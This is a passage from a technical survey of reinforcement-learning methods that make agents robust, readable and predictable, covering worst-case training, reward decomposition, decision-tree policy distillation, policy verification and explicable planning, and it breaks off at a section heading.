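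With *chi-squared divergence*, which adds up squared relative changes in probability, robust learning needs about 1/(1−γ) times as many samples as ordinary learning when σ is about 1. That is about 100 times as many when γ is 0.99. The treatment of rare events probably explains much of this difference. When σ is 1, the adversary can raise a probability of 0.01% to about 1% but can't change a probability of zero, so the agent must learn whether a very rare event is possible.

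*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for the sudden-push game that learns from whole episodes. When the permitted loss ε is small, it needs about as many episodes as ordinary learning, SAH³/ε² for S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. It also produces upper and lower bounds on the policy's return under attack, which an operator could read as a simple summary of what to expect. The result doesn't cover the mixture.

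Learning is much harder if the agent can't choose which states to sample. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) study agents that can only interact with their training environment. A drone trained in calm air might almost never drift over a lake, but could often end up there on a windy day. The researchers measure this mismatch by how much more often a disturbed agent could visit a state than an undisturbed one, and prove that if this ratio has no upper limit, the data needed can grow exponentially.

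### The price in ordinary return

Like a policy with a cost budget, a robust policy can't beat the best ordinary policy in normal conditions. In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor calculated the whole trade-off for a machine that becomes more expensive to run as it wears out. The operator can replace it at any time for a known fee, but running expenses are uncertain. The best policy for the expected expenses cost 16.79 if they held and 29.28 in the worst case. The worst-case policy cost 18.76 and 25.68 respectively, so it was about 12% more expensive in normal conditions and about 12% cheaper in the worst case.

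A designer might prefer a compromise between normal and worst-case performance, but this can make the agent harder to explain. Xu and Mannor give an example with uncertain transitions, in which the agent can choose a certain 5 points or an option that normally gives 8 but gives 4 in the worst case. If the agent reached this state in the normal way, the best compromise is the riskier option. If it got there only because something had already gone wrong, the best choice is the certain 5 points. The best action depends on how the agent reached the state, so the explanation has to include that.

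The loss of ordinary return can also be small or avoidable. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives an example in which the best ordinary policy earns 100 in normal conditions but only 88.56 under one set of disturbances. Policies designed for that type of disturbance still earn between 97.81 and 99.28 in normal conditions. For a different set of disturbances, the robust policy is identical to the ordinary one. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that several policies can be equally good in the worst case but differ in milder conditions. It presents an algorithm that picks a better one with little extra computation. This could also remove some behaviour that has no good explanation, such as a long detour that doesn't improve the worst case.

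Training for the worst case can have a large benefit. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that the best ordinary policy can do roughly as badly in the worst case as an arbitrary policy.

Worst-case training gives mixed results with neural networks. Tessler and colleagues found that it improved return in most of their simulated robot tasks, even without disturbances, partly because the adversary's interference helped the agent explore. But in a pole-balancing task, the sudden-push version did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that the adversary was too strong, or that settings chosen for another robot didn't suit this one. Small changes to the mixture's settings could also lead to very different results.

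Later methods have had similar results. The method in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) matched or beat the ordinary return of competing methods on five simulated tasks and learned at least as quickly. The method in *Taming the Adversary* (2026) clearly helped with a double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode, but helped less with a milder single-pendulum task. Random forces did not reproduce the benefit on the double pendulum, which suggests that the adversary's choice of disturbance mattered.

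### RAISE: separate values under the disturbance

*RAISE* (February 2026) combines the mixture with reward decomposition. Each part of the reward, c, has its own critic, which estimates the future reward of that type if the adversary interferes at every step. The agent chooses its action to maximise the total of these values, while the adversary tries to minimise the same total. Both choices then determine the update for every part:

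$$Q_c(s,m) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c\big(s', m_\alpha(a_P^{+}, a_A^{+})\big), \qquad (a_P^{+},a_A^{+}) = \arg\max_{a_P}\min_{a_A}\sum_{k} Q_k\big(s', m_\alpha(a_P,a_A)\big)$$

Here m is the mixed action, s′ is the next state and k runs over the parts of the reward.

The researchers prove that the decomposition doesn't reduce worst-case return when a table can hold all the values. Adding the updates for all the parts gives the same update as a robust agent with a single critic. That update multiplies the largest error by at most γ each round, so the total converges to the same optimum. With γ at 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the error to 1% of its starting size or less.

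The proof covers only policies that take one fixed action in each state, so it guarantees the drone at the pole a clearance of 0.8 metres, although choosing by coin toss would achieve 0.9 metres. It also covers only the total, but an explanation depends on the separate values.

To explain why the agent chose action a instead of b, the method takes the adversary's disturbance in the current state, a_A, and applies it to both actions:

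$$\Delta_c = \frac{Q_c(s,m_\alpha(a,a_A)) - Q_c(s,m_\alpha(b,a_A))}{\sum_{k}\big|Q_k(s,m_\alpha(a,a_A)) - Q_k(s,m_\alpha(b,a_A))\big|}$$

The scores lie between −1 and 1, and their absolute values add up to 1. The method then finds a minimal sufficient explanation and puts it into a sentence that names the disturbance and the main parts of the reward.

Comparing two actions under the same disturbance can be misleading. If the drone passes to the right of the pole, the adversary pushes it left and the clearance is 0.8 metres. With the same push, passing to the left would give 1 metre, so left looks better. But if the drone had gone left, the adversary would have pushed it right. The method can therefore fail to justify one of the best fixed actions, even if every critic is exact.

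The extra critics also add computation. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, 10,000 rounds of training took 37.9 seconds with one critic and 58.4 seconds with three. Without an adversary, training an agent with three critics took 30.3 seconds. The researchers could have used one network with several outputs, but they worried that its parts would influence each other.

### What the tests found

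The researchers trained three kinds of agent on three simulated robots: an ordinary agent, a robust agent with one critic and a robust agent with separate critics. They then tested the agents under 121 combinations of robot mass and friction, using 11 values of each. All but one of these settings differed from training. The two robust agents had similar average returns on every robot, and the ordinary agent did worst. The robust agents did not succeed in exactly the same settings, perhaps because neural networks only approximate the best policy.

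These results are optimistic because the researchers used the test settings to choose which version of each agent to report. They saved a version every 2,000 steps during a million steps of training and kept the one that passed a return threshold in the most test settings. An engineer who doesn't know the deployment conditions can't do this. The researchers selected versions this way for all three methods, but doing so favours methods whose performance fluctuates more. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports the median of 17 runs to deal with variation between them.

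To test the explanations, the researchers doubled Hopper's mass. The ordinary agent fell over, while the robust one stayed upright. The researchers compared the two agents' actions just before the fall, from five different starts. The reward for staying upright had an average score of 0.78 in favour of the robust action (standard deviation 0.14), which fits the outcome.

The researchers also concluded that the robust agent gave up energy efficiency to stay upright, but the evidence for this is weak. The energy score averaged −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The absolute values of the three scores must add up to 1 and the speed score was close to zero, so the absolute value of the energy score must have averaged about 0.2. Since the score itself averaged only −0.04, energy use must have favoured the robust action in some of the five cases. The critics had also learned from a robot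 of normal mass, so their values don't describe the heavier one.

In the other test, an agent had to reach a goal between two cliffs. The ordinary agent moved along the edge, while the robust one stayed farther from it. The researchers explained the robust agent's action at five key states, then repeated the calculation without the disturbance.

| State | Main reason with the disturbance | Main reason without it |
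|---|---|---|
| Start | Avoiding the cliff | Avoiding the cliff |
| Halfway, on the ordinary agent's path | Reaching the goal | Reaching the goal |
| Halfway, on the robust agent's path | Reaching the goal | Avoiding the cliff |
| Near the goal, on the ordinary agent's path | Reaching the goal | None |
| Near the goal, on the robust agent's path | Avoiding the cliff and reaching the goal | None |

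The explanation changed in three of the five states, and in two of those it disappeared because the ordinary agent's action looked better on every part of the reward. The drone near the building illustrates this problem. But the researchers removed the disturbance only from the current action, and the critics' estimates still accounted for later interference by the adversary. An ordinary explanation method, with critics trained without disturbances, might produce different explanations again.

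Another test checked whether the reasons changed sensibly when the researchers compared the agent's action with one that moved towards the cliff and one that moved away from it. Directly above the cliff, avoiding it was the main reason in 61.9% of the explained cases when the alternative moved towards it, and in 16.7% when the alternative moved away.

### Where the explanations fail

The method often gave no explanation. The researchers compared the robust agent's action with the ordinary agent's along the robust agent's path. In 35% to 45% of states, the method could not name any part of the reward as the reason for the robust agent's choice, because the ordinary action had the higher total. This share changed little as the researchers added random noise to the agent's movements, though it rose slightly at the highest noise level.

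Of these cases, 70% to 85% were near-ties, where the two actions' values differed by no more than 5%. Giving no reason is sensible there, since the choice hardly matters. In the rest, which make up roughly 5% to 14% of all states, the agent's own critics gave the alternative a clearly better value. Errors in the critics could explain this, as could using the same disturbance for both actions.

The robust agent's explanations were also doubtful away from its usual path. Halfway along the ordinary agent's path, the agent was close to the cliff, but the cliff score was −0.27 and the goal score was 0.66. The researchers can't tell whether the explanation is wrong, probably because the robust agent had not visited that state in training, or right, because the disturbance was keeping the agent from reaching the goal. An operator couldn't tell either. The researchers suggest training an ensemble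 of critics or giving explanations only near states the agent usually visits. A check on epistemic uncertainty could serve the same purpose.

The researchers did not test the explanations on people, who might not understand a sentence that describes the disturbance as a pair of numbers. Their results support including the disturbance in an explanation, but they don't show that worst-case training makes an agent easier to explain, because the researchers did not compare robust and ordinary agents on this.

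### An earlier link between clarity and robustness

An older method, DIGR, improved saliency maps and robustness together. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, wanted saliency maps that a self-driving car could produce as it drove. The usual method of blurring parts of the image gave clear maps but took 0.97 seconds per map. The car's camera took a picture every 0.05 seconds, so it had taken about 19 more by the time a map was ready. A faster method calculates the network's *gradient*, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each input. It took 0.002 seconds per map, but the maps were noisy.

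DIGR trains a new policy whose gradients are easier to read. For each sampled state, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[P_i \le 0.1\big]\,G_i \;+\; \beta\, D(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}})$$

P_i is the importance of input i computed by the slow method on the old policy, and G_i is its importance computed from the new policy's gradients. The first term penalises gradients on inputs with low P_i. The second term, weighted by β, penalises the new policy for acting differently from the old one. The new policy's return matched the old one's, though preparing the slow maps and retraining took extra computation.

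Xing and colleagues tested the maps on a small grid game in which a red agent has to fetch a green object. They scored each method by how well it ranked the important inputs, the agent and the target, above the unimportant empty squares, where 1 is perfect. DIGR scored 0.997, compared with 0.840 for the old policy's plain gradients and 0.989 for the slow blurring method. However, guided backpropagation, another fast method, had already scored 0.993 on the old policy. The test also assumes that the agent relies on the inputs that should matter, and Atrey and colleagues showed that this kind of assumption can be wrong.

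The new policies were also much more robust to four kinds of attack that slightly change the input, in both the grid game and the driving task. Training a copy of the policy without the gradient penalty helped only slightly. The same change probably produced both benefits, because a network that hardly responds to irrelevant pixels has a cleaner saliency map and is harder to mislead through those pixels. But these attacks use gradients to find weaknesses, so the penalty may have hidden some weaknesses instead of removing them. Attacks that don't use gradients would help check this. This robustness also differs from that of the worst-case agents, because Xing and colleagues disturbed what the agent saw and not what it did.

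## Restricting the policy to a readable form

DIGR's retrained policy was still a neural network, so people needed saliency maps to interpret it. A designer can avoid the need for these maps by requiring a policy that a person can read, such as a short decision tree, though it may earn less return than a network. The designer can either fit the tree to imitate a trained network or train the tree directly.

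### Imitating a trained network

The simplest way to imitate a network is behavioural cloning, which records the states the network visits and fits a decision tree to its actions there. The tree then has no examples for the states that its own errors lead it into. DAgger addresses this by letting the tree control the agent. The network labels each state the tree reaches with the action it would have taken, and DAgger fits a new tree to all the examples so far.

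VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, also gives more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, write the weight as

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where V(s) is the return the network expects from state s and Q(s,a) is the return it expects after action a. If the worst action in open sky loses a drone 1 point and the worst action beside a building loses 100, the state beside the building counts a hundred times as much. A tree with few leaves will therefore tend to use them near buildings.

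VIPER can still fail because the network learned its strategy without regard to what a small tree can represent.

### Learning the tree directly

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) presents CUSTARD, which makes building a decision tree part of the agent's task. Suppose a drone's state consists of its battery level and the wind speed, both between 0 and 1. At the start of each decision, the policy's input is only those ranges. It can test, for example, whether the battery is below 0.5, which narrows the battery's range and incurs a small penalty. It can then run another test or take an ordinary action, such as flying north, after which the ranges reset.

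The policy receives only the ranges that the readings fall in, so it always takes the same action when the ranges are the same. This makes it a decision tree, with questions as nodes and flight actions as leaves. The critic receives the full state during training, but the finished tree does not need the critic.

Topin and colleagues ran one of their tests in PotholeWorld, a three-lane road 50 units long. The first lane gives 10% less reward per unit, and each pothole in the other two lanes subtracts 5 points. The best possible return is 50. They fitted VIPER trees to two experts, a DQN and a policy calculated by backward induction. They also combined CUSTARD with three learning algorithms, one of which, MFEC, estimates returns from similar past experiences.

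| Method | Return | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER, DQN expert | 46.30 | 6.00 |
| VIPER, calculated expert | 46.31 | 9.18 |
| CUSTARD with DQN | 46.92 | 5.36 |
| CUSTARD with PPO | 45.39 | 1.04 |
| CUSTARD with MFEC | 49.18 | 9.74 |

Always staying in the first lane, a rule with no questions, earns a return of about 45, and VIPER's tree with six levels of questions earned only about one point more. The difference between the methods was clearer when the researchers limited the depth of the trees. CUSTARD used the first lane when its tree was too shallow to avoid the potholes, while VIPER earned a low return because it still imitated an expert that changed lanes.

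Later work found that this kind of training is unreliable. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, tested it with PPO and a related algorithm on seven tiny problems, each with 16 data points and two inputs. A tree of depth two could classify the data perfectly in every problem, but neither algorithm consistently found the best tree over five runs per problem.

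The policy has to choose its next question without seeing the state, and it must end up with one fixed choice for each set of ranges. Learning such policies is an open problem in general. When the researchers replaced parts of the algorithm with exact calculations, they found that failures came mainly from using neural networks to approximate the policy or its values. Rewarding the policy for keeping some randomness during training reduced the effect of the approximation errors. They also found a way to compute the best tree efficiently, but only for classification, where, unlike in drone control, an action does not affect the next state.

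### Which form is best depends on the problem

Kohler and colleagues (2025) compared several readable forms of policy without using human participants. They used the time a computer takes to choose an action as a stand-in for how hard it is for a reader to work out the action in one state, and the policy's size in bytes as a stand-in for how hard it is to read the whole policy. They first rewrote every policy as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time, because fast library code otherwise hid the differences between large and small policies of the same type.

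They compared 15 types of policy:

- linear policies, which score each action with a weighted sum of the inputs;
- decision trees, with five sizes from 4 to 128 nodes;
- oblique trees, whose questions can combine several inputs, with the same five sizes;
- small neural networks, with four sizes from 2×2 to 16×16.

The researchers trained about 40,000 policies, each to imitate an existing network in one of 16 environments: eight classic control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games. The Atari policies received object positions instead of pixels. DAgger worked better than behavioural cloning.

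Trees were easier to read than neural networks by the time measure, but by the size measure a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because reading a whole tree means reading every branch.

The type of policy that best balanced readability and return also varied, from a neural network in Lunar Lander to a tree in the Atari game Pong. In Lunar Lander, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing return. In Pong, only policies that reached a certain level of readability solved the game, perhaps because simpler policies generalise better. No readable policy solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs. The number of inputs was by far the best predictor of the time measure.

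The researchers kept the highest-return policy of each type and then ran it on 100 new episodes, so these results show what a designer can achieve after many attempts. They note that their measures agree with earlier user studies on some questions, such as whether trees are easier to understand than equations. But a computer can multiply numbers that mean nothing to a person. Someone could work through the arithmetic of a 16×16 network, find that the lander fires its left engine, and still not know why.

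### How much return an imitation can lose

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, adapt an earlier theorem to limit the return that a readable policy loses. If π_E is the original network, π_I is the readable policy and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

$$R(\pi_I) - R(\pi_E) \;\ge\; A \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\delta^2$$

The term A adds up how much better or worse the readable policy's actions are than the network's, according to the network's estimates, in the states the network visits. It is usually negative. The other term accounts for the readable policy ending up in different states from the network, and it depends on δ, the largest total difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state.

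The loss is therefore small if the readable policy always stays close to the network and each of its mistakes reduces the return only slightly. By the same formula, fidelity is a poor predictor of return, since a tree can agree with the network in 99% of states and crash in the rest.

The bound is a very weak guarantee. When γ is 0.99, the fraction is 495,000, while the total return can't exceed 100. The second term stays below one point only if δ is below about 0.0014. If a tree and a network each take one fixed action per state and disagree in even one state, δ is 2 and the bound is useless.

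Dispoto and colleagues use the formula to design a training method instead. Their readable policy is a *logistic regression*, which gives each action a score from a weighted sum of the inputs and turns the scores into probabilities. Training rewards actions that the network rates highly and penalises differences from the network's probabilities. Unlike DAgger, the method needs only one set of recorded episodes.

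They tested it on a pendulum task with 100 actions, many of which had nearly the same effect. Adding the network's ratings gave a higher and steadier return than imitation alone. In a task where a car builds up speed to leave a valley, small errors matter less, and imitation alone was enough.

The method also clarified the behaviour of an agent trained to trade a financial asset. Most of the inputs had seemed important to the original model, but the readable policy came down to one rule, to buy when the volume of buy orders at the best price exceeds the volume of sell orders and to sell short when it is lower. A trader could see at once from this rule that it makes money only because the simulation had no transaction costs.

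Experiments with other readable policies also show that fidelity and return can diverge. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted three kinds of policy to each network's recorded actions. The table gives each policy's return as a percentage of the original network's.

| Game and original agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
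| Ms. Pacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression did badly because it predicts the action's number. If actions 2 and 8 are about equally likely, it may choose action 5, which might be unsuitable. In the last row, the tree agreed with the network in 78% of states and the logistic regression in 73%, yet the logistic regression earned over four times as much reward as the tree. It also earned nearly twice as much as the network, so the network was probably a poor one to imitate.

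### Can people follow the trees?

SILVER, a method designed for agents with two actions, groups states by their SHAP scores, finds states on the border between groups and fits a simple model to them. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends it to agents with more actions and labels each border state with the action the network would take. Qian and Zhao tested a tree on 30 people with some training in reinforcement learning.

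Participants saw states from Ms. Pacman together with the tree, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded participants' accuracy and response times. After four trials, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

This design tests whether people can follow a tree from top to bottom, which is only part of understanding an agent. The tree's inputs were 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network had extracted from the screen. One path checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then makes similar checks on features 4 and 2, and ends at action 7. A person can follow this path without learning whether Ms. Pacman is chasing a pellet or fleeing from a ghost. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the inputs lack meaning. They conclude that the method improves human understanding, but they did not compare the tree with any other explanation.

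The tree was also fit to very little data. Ms. Pacman has nine actions, so there are 36 pairs of groups and only 36 border states. *ReShap*, the follow-up, used every state from 1,000 episodes instead of the border states. It also describes a larger study with 50 participants, but it used the same game and task. Trees for Lunar Lander would be a better test, because their inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle.

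### Checking a small policy formally

A small policy is also easier for a computer to check. A decision tree with ten leaves divides all possible states into ten regions and takes one action in each. To verify that a drone never descends when it is within two metres of the ground, a program only has to check whether the region of any "descend" leaf includes such a height. A neural network has no such list of regions, so a program has to analyse all its neurons together.

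Kohler and colleagues measured how the time needed to verify a policy depends on its readability. In Lunar Lander, a typical question is whether the policy pushes the lander downwards in any state close to the ground. The policy passes if the verification program proves that there is no such state. The researchers generated 500 random questions for each environment and timed the ones that the policies passed. Verification time fell exponentially as the policies became more readable by either measure.

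The researchers timed only neural networks, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable. The random questions aren't real safety rules, and the researchers say that writing questions to cover every risk is an open problem. Each question covers only the policy's choice in a given state, so an engineer also needs a model of the environment to find out whether a sequence of choices ends in a crash.

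If a regulator requires proof that a policy is safe, a designer may choose a decision tree with slightly lower return over a neural network that would take too long to verify.

### Making a safe policy smaller

Designers can also start with a policy that is already safe and make it readable. *SOS* ("safe, optimal and small"; Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) does this for systems that combine continuous quantities, such as speed, with discrete ones, such as gears. An existing program, UPPAAL Stratego, finds the actions that keep the system safe in each state and then learns which of them perform best. Its output is a very long list that is hard to read or to load into a small device.

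Ashok and colleagues turn the list into a much smaller decision tree that can run on embedded hardware. The tree may choose differently from the list, but they still guarantee its safety and how close it comes to the best performance. They can shrink the tree further by giving up some performance while keeping the safety guarantee.

The tree can be simpler where more than one action is safe. Suppose a drone may safely fly north or east in one region and only north in the region beside it. If east is slightly faster in the first region, the best policy needs a test to separate the two regions. A tree that assigns north to both doesn't need the test, and the drone is a little slower but just as safe. Here a safety constraint does help to make the policy readable, because it determines which details the tree can leave out. Trees that explain a shield show only which actions it allows, whereas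 these trees also choose among them.

Newer methods search for small trees more efficiently. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) looks for the shallowest tree that maximises, or nearly maximises, the probability of reaching a set of target states. Its search was orders of magnitude faster than the previous best exact method. In a problem with 1.5 million states, the method made an existing tree 90% smaller while losing 1% of the optimal performance. *SPOT* (2025) reports solid improvements on difficult problems but leaves very large ones to future work.

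A 1% loss in performance can be a large loss in safety. If the best policy delivers a package without a crash 99.5% of the time, a tree with 99% of that performance succeeds about 98.5% of the time, so it fails about three times as often. Designers who compress a policy should set the limit on the failure rate itself, or keep safety out of the trade-off as Ashok and colleagues do. Like a shield, all these methods need an accurate model of the environment.

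### Readable constraints

Sometimes the designer doesn't know the safety rules in advance. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) describes a way to learn them from an expert's behaviour. The method has examples only of what the expert did, so it fits a decision tree to that one class and treats the areas the expert avoided as possibly forbidden. It then rewrites the tree as a list of separate rules that a person can read.

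Many of these rules will be spurious, because an expert also avoids places that are merely useless. The method therefore checks which rules a reward-seeking agent breaks while earning high rewards. Suppose the expert's drone never flew low over a playground or to the far side of a lake. If a learning agent often takes a shortcut low over the playground, the expert probably had a reason not to, so the method keeps that rule. If the agent never flies to the far side of the lake either, the method drops the rule against going there.

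Dropping rules makes the list shorter, but a dropped rule may describe a real danger. If the company later starts delivering to the far side of the lake, the drone will have no rule against flying there. The expert might also have avoided the playground out of habit, which the method would treat as a safety rule. A person can look for both kinds of mistake in a readable list, but only by comparing it with the full set of rules.

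The constrained normalizing flow policies of Rietz and colleagues make some of the policy's own steps readable. A *normalizing flow* is a series of reversible transformations that turns one probability distribution into another. Suppose a drone can move up to 5 metres left or right, but a battery rule limits it to 2 metres either way and a wall on its left rules out moving left. A simple flow could multiply every proposed move by 0.4, then shift and shrink the result to fit between 0 and 2 metres to the right. A proposal to move 3 metres left would become 1.2 metres left after the battery step and 0.4 metres right after the wall step.

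These steps show an operator that the battery rule shortened the move and the wall reversed it. Every move also satisfies the rules by construction, so the designer doesn't need a separate shield, as long as the rules are correct and the drone's sensors measure the wall's position accurately. But the steps don't explain the original proposal to go left, which still comes from a learned distribution.

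## Making behaviour match what people expect

Someone who works beside a robot rarely has time to read its decision tree. They will need fewer explanations if the robot does what they expect, a quality that researchers call *explicability*. Expected behaviour often yields less reward than the best policy. It can also be dangerous, because the robot may have information that the person lacks.

### Two models of one robot

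*Safe Explicable Planning* (SEP; Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) uses two models of the same agent. The first, the agent's own, contains the real effects of its actions and the designer's reward. The second contains a person's beliefs about both. SEP assumes that people expect the policy that would earn the highest return if their beliefs were true, so it defines a policy's explicability as the return it would earn in the person's model.

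In their main example, a robot passes a box to a person by putting it down either at A, within easy reach, or at B, further away. A water cup stands near A. If the cup is empty, A is the better place. If it is full, the robot might tip it over and cause an electric shock, but the person, who may not be aware of the difference, still expects A. The table uses invented numbers for this example, with a 5% chance of tipping the cup and a penalty of 100 points for spilling water.

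| Place | Robot's model, cup empty | Robot's model, cup full | Person's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Earlier methods, including *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022), add a weighted measure of explicability to the return. When the cup is full and the weight is 2, A scores 5 + 2 × 10 = 25 and B scores 8 + 2 × 7 = 22, so the robot chooses A and puts the box next to the full cup. A weight of 0.5 would make it choose B, which is correct here, but the same weight might not work for the next task.

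SEP replaces the weight with a bound. It looks for the policy with the highest return in the person's model among those that do nearly as well as possible in the agent's own:

$$\max_\pi V_H^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_R^{\pi}(s) \ge \delta\, V_R^{*}(s) \;\text{ for every state } s$$

V_H and V_R are the returns from state s in the person's model and the robot's, and V_R* is the best return the robot could earn. The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.9 and a full cup, a policy's return must be at least 7.2, so the robot must choose B. With an empty cup, A is still allowed. The bound applies from every state, so it holds throughout the task.

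"Safe" here means only that a policy is not much worse than the best one. If the chance of tipping the full cup were 0.5%, A would be worth 9.5 points, more than B, so the robot would choose A and spill water on one handover in 200. The bound also works only with positive returns. If the best possible return is −10, a δ of 0.9 sets the bound at −9, which even the best policy can't reach.

### How SEP finds a policy

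One test environment, a grid beside a cliff, has only 16 states with four actions each, but about 4.3 billion possible policies. SEP first discards any action that would break the bound even if the robot behaved perfectly afterwards.

A policy built from the remaining actions can still break the bound, because small losses add up. An earlier technique deals with this by setting a stricter threshold for each action. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.9, every action must be worth at least 99.9% of the best one. This rules out some acceptable policies, such as one that takes a single larger loss, so SEP checks whole policies instead.

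Its exact search starts from the agent's best policy, replaces one action at a time with one that is no better in the agent's model, and abandons a line of changes once the return from any state falls below the bound. The search doesn't miss any acceptable policy, because each can be reached through changes that never raise the return, so every policy along the way also satisfies the bound. It returns every acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy beats in the person's model, where beating means doing at least as well from every state and better from at least one.

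A faster, greedy search makes changes that raise the return in the person's model and keeps those that satisfy the bound. Hanni and colleagues state a theorem that it always returns one of the policies the exact search would return, but the theorem seems to fail in some cases. Suppose a drone with a best return of 10 passes two junctions. A detour at the first loses 0.9 points and gains 1 in the person's model, while a detour at the second loses 0.8 and gains 6. With δ at 0.9, the drone can take only one detour. If the search starts at the first junction, it keeps that detour, can't add the other and stops. Taking only the second detour would have been better in the person's model from both junctions.

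On the small cliff grid with δ = 0.9, the exact search examined about 149,000 policies in 90 minutes, while the greedy search examined 19 in under a second. For a cave with 2,116 states, the researchers sorted them into 15 groups and required the same action throughout each group. The guarantees hold only if the same action is actually appropriate for every state in a group.

In the cliff environments, the robot can't slip, so its best policy follows the edge. The person believes it can slip and expects it to stay as far away as possible. SEP's policies kept some distance from the cliff, but less than the person expected. The researchers suggest setting δ from the returns. In one cliff grid, the shortest path earns 94 and the longest safe detour earns 90, so a δ of 90/94, or 0.957, allows every safe path and excludes falls, which earn far less.

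In a test with a physical robot, a user expected the robot to put a napkin beside her plate, not realising that a vase of water limited its arm movement. The robot's best policy was to leave the napkin by the vase, further from her. With δ at 0.85, it drove around to her side first, and with δ at 0.80, it moved the vase first. Both policies put the napkin by her plate as she expected, but the extra steps may have surprised her. The researchers did not report asking users whether the behaviour matched their expectations.

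### Learning expected behaviour within a cost budget

SEP needs complete models of the task. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, present a method for agents that learn by trial and error, SEPS, which also separates safety from return:

$$\max_\pi X(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi) \ge d_0, \qquad C_i(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for each } i$$

X is the policy's explicability, R is its return and each C_i is one kind of expected cost. The designer sets the lowest acceptable return, d₀, and the cost budgets, d_i. A robot could then have a budget for spilled water that it can't exceed, even for a faster handover. But if the budgets are too tight for the required return, no policy satisfies both. SEP doesn't have this problem when returns are positive, because the agent's best policy meets SEP's bound.

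SEPS builds on constrained policy optimization, the algorithm that Mani and colleagues used in their pen-turning tests. At each update, the algorithm considers only policies close to the current one, because its estimates of reward and cost are unreliable further away. It picks the one that most improves the objective while meeting the constraints. If the current policy exceeds the cost limit, the algorithm reduces cost first. In SEPS, the objective is explicability, and the return becomes another constraint.

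The algorithm is meant to limit risk during and after training, but it relies on estimates. Mani and colleagues' agents dropped the pen thousands of times while learning.

A budget on average cost can also work against explicability. Like the drone with two routes, the robot may do best by choosing at random, putting the box next to the full cup on some handovers and at B on the rest. That raises its average explicability, but the person sees it do different things in identical situations. SEP avoids this by considering only policies that take one fixed action in each state.

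### Explaining the surprise instead

A robot can also do something unexpected and explain it. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a planner that weighs this against doing what people expect. In the paper's example, a robot searches a collapsed building for a commander whose map is out of date, and the route the commander expects is blocked. To explain its best route, the robot has to make three corrections to the map. If it instead clears some rubble and takes a route closer to the expected one, it has to make only one.

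Here, an explanation is a list of corrections to the person's model that make the robot's plan the best one in that model too. The corrections matter because, as *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) points out, an explanation based on the agent's model won't make sense to a person whose beliefs differ from it.

The planner, called MEGA, minimises

$$|E| + \alpha\,\big(W(\pi) - W^{*}\big)$$

where |E| is the number of corrections, W is the total effort of the plan's actions and W* is the effort of the robot's best plan. With α at zero, the robot does whatever needs the least explaining. With a high α, it follows its best plan and explains as much as necessary. MEGA has to search only once, so the robot can change α later, for example if its radio link gets worse.

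The table shows the average number of corrections and average effort in the search-and-rescue maps. The last column is the resulting score.

| Plan | Corrections | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 1 + 3α |
| As the person expects | 0 | 16 | 10.5α |

Doing exactly what the person expected took nearly three times as much effort as following the best plan. If these averages described a single map, the robot would act as expected when α was below about 0.13, choose the balanced plan between about 0.13 and 0.5, and follow its best plan above that. The averages come from different sets of maps, so the thresholds are only a rough guide.

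The researchers also tested how 27 people responded to the plans. Participants earned points for correctly judging whether a plan was the best possible and lost a few for requesting an explanation. They requested explanations less often when the plan matched their expectations, but still did so almost a third of the time. That rate is uncertain because only 13 responses were for expected plans. The scoring may also have raised it, since a wrong answer lost more points than an explanation did. People requested explanations for the balanced plans about as often as for the robot's best plans, so balancing shortened the explanations but did not make people want fewer of them.

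### Showing the goal

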